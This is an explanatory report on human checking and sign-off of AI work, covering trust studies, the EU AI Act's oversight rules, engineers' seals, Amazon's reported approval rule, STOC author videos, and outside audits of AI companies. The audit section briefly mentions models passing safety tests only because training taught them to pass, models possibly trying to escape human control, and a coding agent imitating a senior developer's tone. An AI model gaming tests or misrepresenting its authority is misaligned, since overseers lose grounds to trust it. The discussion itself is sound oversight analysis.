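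It is also unclear whether people trust work because they believe it was reviewed, or the other way round. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people in six countries about AI in journalism. According to MediaPost, only a third thought that journalists always or often checked AI output before publishing it. Among people who strongly trusted the news, 57% thought so, compared with 19% of those who distrusted it. Few of them can have seen a newsroom check anything, so many probably assumed that organisations they already trusted were careful. Readers who liked the investment report may likewise have assumed that someone competent had reviewed it.

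### Who gets the blame and the credit

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied the reverse arrangement, in which an AI checks a human expert. In a simulation, 157 people played a student choosing courses with a human adviser's help. For some, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid choice. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book or by asking an AI to check, or an AI monitoring the conversation pointed it out. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

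People who saw a mistake trusted the adviser less, even though the mistake had done no harm. They rated the adviser lower on expertise, integrity and goodwill, and were less willing to use the adviser again. But they did not trust the AI more for catching the mistake. Whether the adviser called on the AI or the AI stepped in by itself made no significant difference.

The AI in this simulation was always right when it intervened, so the study can't show how people would react to its mistakes. The study also had too few participants to rule out small differences between the arrangements. Kim and colleagues conclude that people still held the human expert responsible, but they inferred this from the trust ratings and did not ask about responsibility directly.

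If they are right, an AI that catches errors doesn't replace the person people expect to answer for them. The results also suggest that experts have an incentive not to disclose their own mistakes. A developer who tells the shop owner about a mistake he has just corrected may lose some of her trust, while one who never notices the same mistake appears to have made none. In the simulation, even advisers who found their own mistakes in the rule book lost trust. An owner who prefers reviewers with no visible mistakes may therefore end up with one who is worse at finding mistakes.

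### The reasons people give

People often mention accuracy when researchers ask why they want a human involved. *Exploring Patient Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports interviews with patients in the United Kingdom about using AI in decisions on treating several conditions at once. Participants wanted reassurance that the AI's output was accurate, and they wanted human oversight as a safeguard. One 65-year-old man wanted a second opinion built in "because AI is not foolproof". Others worried that an algorithm would miss differences between individuals.

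Patients can want a professional's judgement and still find AI useful. Two common answers in *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management* were that a chatbot helped people make sense of symptoms before seeking professional help (22 people) and that chatbots should never replace a professional diagnosis (23 people).

These explanations deserve some weight, since people may well know what worries them, but they are weaker evidence of what changes people's behaviour. Participants in the online banking experiment had low expectations of a banker's accuracy but still followed the banker's advice more. Someone who feels calmer after seeing a doctor's name may say she wanted a second opinion, because that is a more respectable reason.

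Many people also know they can't check an AI's work themselves. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a poll of 1,036 US adults, only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate. The other 80% may have to rely on someone else's check.

The stakes for other people may matter as well. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. People may want to appeal such decisions, so having someone to question or blame probably matters more there than for a medical scan. However, between 45% and 54% didn't want AI used in these decisions at all, and an expert's check would not satisfy them. The survey was online and its sample was not random, although the researchers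 weighted it to match the population.

### When the preference makes sense

Credentials are a good reason to want someone's approval when the people who hold them find more errors. Skilled programmers found more silent defects than beginners in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, but the bankers did not make the AI's advice detectably more accurate. So the shop owner has a better reason to want a developer than the bank's customers had to want a banker.

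It can be reasonable to want a person to be responsible for the work even if that person doesn't make it more accurate. If the refund page leaks customers' addresses, somebody may have to explain what happened and pay for the damage, and an AI agent cannot pay. A developer who would share the loss also has a reason to check carefully. Some laws and contracts require a responsible person as well. But making someone responsible prevents little harm unless they have the time and authority to act on what they find. In-Mind gives the example of a doctor who oversees an AI tool but cannot change its decisions. Patients may wrongly believe that they can contest a diagnosis by talking to the doctor.

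Reassurance without a check can do good or harm, depending on the quality of the work. Suppose a banker's name leads customers to change 20 loan decisions to match the advice, however good the advice is. If the advice is right on 70% of those loans, 14 decisions become right and six become wrong. If it is right on 40%, eight become right and 12 become wrong. At the savings bank, seven of the ten recommendations were right, and customers who saw that a banker was involved earned more on average. Yang and colleagues warn that the same effect could lead people to follow bad advice.

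It is easy to attach an expert's name to work that no expert produced. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 142 people answers to health questions, written either by professionals or by the language model GPT-4, and sometimes mislabelled the source. People trusted an answer more when it was labelled as a human professional's than when it was labelled as AI, even if GPT-4 had written it. They also tended to trust GPT-4's answers more than the professionals'.

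A professional style may appeal to people even without an expert label. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 US adults financial advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. The recommendation stayed the same, but some of the labels were false or missing. An expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. The style affected more of people's judgements than the label did, and they liked the planner's style best even without a label. Kapadia and colleagues point out that anyone can imitate a professional manner without the expertise, review or accountability it suggests. A coding agent, for example, can easily write its closing message in the tone of a senior developer.

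All these experiments concern advice or information, while the shop owner has to decide whether to put an agent's software online. The bank's customers had formed an opinion of each loan and could weigh the banker's advice against it. The owner has no opinion about the login check, so an expert's approval might influence her even more. It might also influence her less, because she can see the page working and may feel no need for reassurance. An experiment could test this by giving owners the same agent-built page, varying what they are told about who reviewed it, and recording whether they put it online.

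Until then, she can protect herself by asking the developer what he tested before he approved the page. If he says only that the code looked fine, she has someone to question and perhaps blame, but not much more reason to think her customers' records are safe.

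## Rules about who must check and sign

The shop owner can choose whether to have a developer check her refund page. For some kinds of work, though, a law, a professional body or an employer decides who must check it and who must sign it. These rules show what institutions expect of a checker, but they rarely come with measurements of how many errors checkers catch.

### What EU law requires of an overseer

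The European Union's AI Act sets special rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 is mostly about design. The text in force since July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

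Knowing that an AI makes mistakes may not help reviewers much. The marketers in Virk and Liu's study saw a warning on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and they still didn't catch any flaw consistently.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. But this rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

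Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* gives the same wording from the July 2026 text.

The latest amendments to the EU AI Act changed when its high-risk duties apply. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they are now in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026. Some systems already on the market will also get a grace period.

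A trained non-expert could probably qualify as an overseer. Article 26 does not mention a degree, a licence or the ability to program. VDE, a German technology association, interprets "competence" using the Act's article on AI literacy, which covers the ability to use AI systems in an informed way. A recruiter who has learned how a system ranks applicants, where it tends to go wrong and how to overrule it might therefore qualify without being able to build one.

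But what is "necessary" presumably depends on the system. If malfunctions show up only in technical logs, the recruiter would need to learn to read them or work with someone who can. Appointing someone with the right job title is not enough. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often assume an organisational chart satisfies Article 26. Nobody knows how strictly regulators will interpret the article, because it doesn't yet apply to high-risk systems.

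Neither article would cover the refund page, which is not a high-risk system. If the shop owner used AI to rank job applicants, she would become a deployer and have to find a competent overseer, possibly herself after some training. Under the Act, a deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of annual turnover. The deployer pays the fine even if the breach came from an employee's poor oversight.

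### The engineer's seal

In the United States, state-licensed professional engineers must sign and seal the final drawings for projects such as bridges and many buildings. The seal means that the engineer was in "responsible charge" of the work. The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which many states follow, defines this as direct control and personal supervision.

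The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that an engineer in responsible charge must make the engineering decisions or direct the people who make them, and that only reviewing the documents afterwards is not enough. Engineers call sealing work they did not direct "plan stamping", and a state board can reprimand or fine an engineer for it, or suspend or revoke their licence. Many states let an engineer take over a colleague's unfinished project, but the new engineer must check the work thoroughly enough to take full responsibility for it.

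The society's ethics board applied this standard to AI in a 2024 case. An engineer used AI to draft a report and produce design documents for groundwater equipment. He checked the report carefully but gave the designs only a quick, high-level review, and the client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the designs, though it did not object to the use of AI in itself.

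By that standard, the shop owner's freelancer could not seal the refund page just because he had read the agent's finished code. He would first have to decide who may open a customer record, then direct the agent's work. In practice he has no seal, because few programmers hold an engineering licence. The National Council dropped its licensing exam for software engineers in 2019 after few people had taken it.

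An engineer's seal also doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the part that fails. In 1981, two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same steel rods. The steel fabricator later proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved drawings that showed the change, but nobody calculated whether the connections would hold.

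Missouri revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural plans, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer who worked for him. A state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. It ruled that the seal made Gillum responsible for the whole engineering project, including work he had left to others, except for any part he had expressly disclaimed.

Engineers have a strong reason to check because they could lose their licence, and after an accident the seal shows who must explain it. We can't tell from one collapse how often sealed work fails, or whether failures would be more common without seals.

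### What Amazon did or did not require

A company can also impose sign-off on its own staff, as Amazon reportedly did in March 2026. Its shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times then reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder notes that Amazon had always reviewed code, so only the separate approval for AI-assisted work would have been new.

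Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). In a public statement, the company called reports of new approval requirements "false" and said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

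Reporters who saw internal documents describe more concern about AI than Amazon's statement does. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed new uses of generative AI that lacked fully established safeguards among the "contributing factors". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and that a reference to AI-assisted changes had been removed from the later one. CNBC reported that Treadwell also planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

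Both sides could be partly right if Treadwell proposed an approval rule that Amazon never adopted, or if the company adopted a narrower one. The public accounts don't show whether either happened, so the episode is poor evidence that Amazon requires senior approval, and it doesn't show whether such approval would work.

Sign-off might not have prevented the one AI-related incident that Amazon describes. A senior engineer who knew that the wiki was out of date could have caught the mistake, but one who only read the proposed change might have missed it. Amazon blamed its systems for letting one team's error spread too far. Limiting that spread would help whether a person or an agent made the error, much as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions protects customers from their own mistakes and an agent's.

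### Making authors explain their papers

STOC, a conference in theoretical computer science, has tried a rule that tests the person who signs a paper. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The organisers worry about being flooded with submissions and about speakers who cannot answer basic questions on their own work.

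Every submission to STOC 2027 needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the author to be visible and to give the talk themselves, though AI may help with the slides. Authors may not use the video to supply a missing proof or correct an error in the paper. Under STOC's call for papers, every listed author must be human and is responsible for the submission, and authors must disclose substantial use of AI. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions.

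The video tests whether the authors understand their proof, which a proof checker such as Lean cannot test. It doesn't replace Lean, because an author can give a clear talk about a proof that contains a mistake. The rule also resembles responsible charge, since the people who put their names on the paper must show they know what is in it.

The recorded talk is a fairly weak test, though, because an author could rehearse an explanation written by AI and nobody asks questions during the recording. Goldman's warning about well-coached witnesses also applies. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

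The committee's 99 members may not have time to watch many of the videos. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions, and STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last almost 700 hours, or about seven hours per member if only one person watched each video. The organisers call the policies experiments and will announce their decisions on papers in February 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the videos help.

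### Outside auditors for AI companies

Some of the companies that build AI agents have also promised to let outsiders check their work. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December, they agreed to deadlines. According to the White House, quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026.

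The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. But the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and still have no completed audit a year later.

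Deciding what the auditors should check is harder. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI safety has nothing comparable. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test only because its training taught it to pass.

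Reviews by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, show what outside experts can add. In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals of their own was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed for METR, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

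The two organisations agreed that the risk was low, but their different reasons are more useful than their agreement. If the risk is low because the models are limited, that conclusion may no longer hold when Anthropic builds a more capable one. A reader without the expertise to assess the argument might have noticed only the agreement.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, called their own review "relatively lightweight", and could not have published it if Anthropic had objected. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

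METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

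To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for the assessment. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. Outside readers have to take much of the argument on trust, as the owner does with her developer, but they know that someone independent has seen the evidence.

### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) gives a reason to distrust many sign-off rules. Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

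One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed that a valve had received the command to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. But the valve had stuck open, and cooling water was escaping. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although the instruments had misled them. Like the healthcare platform's backup monitors, the light showed an intermediate step instead of the result.

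A sign-off rule could put a senior programmer in the same position. Suppose she has to approve 30 AI-assisted changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to read properly. Reading them all would take ten hours, so she will approve some without reading them, even before approval fatigue sets in. If one of them brings down the site, the record will include her approval but probably not the fact that her employer gave her too little time.

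In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect. He argues that these policies can therefore do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, even if that official rarely notices its mistakes.

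Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people often can't avoid, so his argument applies less strongly to a refund page. It does apply to the high-risk systems under the AI Act, some of which public authorities use. If an agency adopts a system only because an overseer will be present, the overseer has to prevent more harm than the system adds.

He proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public should have a chance to review and approve the case. For an AI agent, the agency could provide that evidence by planting known errors in the agent's work and publishing the share that the overseers catch.

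### What could make a signature meaningful

Both objections are strongest against a signature from someone who could not have changed the outcome. A signer with the authority to refuse, enough time to check and access to the evidence is in a better position:

| Arrangement | Authority | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer under the AI Act | Can override or stop the system | Not specified, beyond "necessary support" | Must be able to monitor the system and interpret its output |
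| Engineer with a seal | Can refuse to seal | Up to the engineer and client | Directs the work |
| Amazon's reported rule | Could refuse approval | Unknown | Could presumably read the change |
| STOC reviewer | Can recommend rejection | Need not watch the video | Paper and video |
| METR's October review | Could only give an opinion, which Anthropic could block | "Relatively lightweight" | One internal report |

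Authority is the easiest of the three to write into a rule but can be hard to use. An engineer who refuses to seal a drawing may lose the client, and an employee who stops a system may annoy her manager. But the engineer also has a personal reason to refuse, because he could lose his licence for sealing bad work. The AI Act requires overseers to have authority but gives them no comparable reason to use it.

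Review time costs money, so employers have an incentive to allow too little of it. A rule could help by limiting how many changes one person may approve in a day, much as the STOC conference limits how many papers one author may submit.

Access mattered in METR's October review, whose judgement of Anthropic's monitoring depended partly on examples that the public could not see. But even with much wider access in its next assessment, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too. The shop owner's developer has an easier job, because once he has access to a test copy of the refund page, he can try to open a stranger's order.
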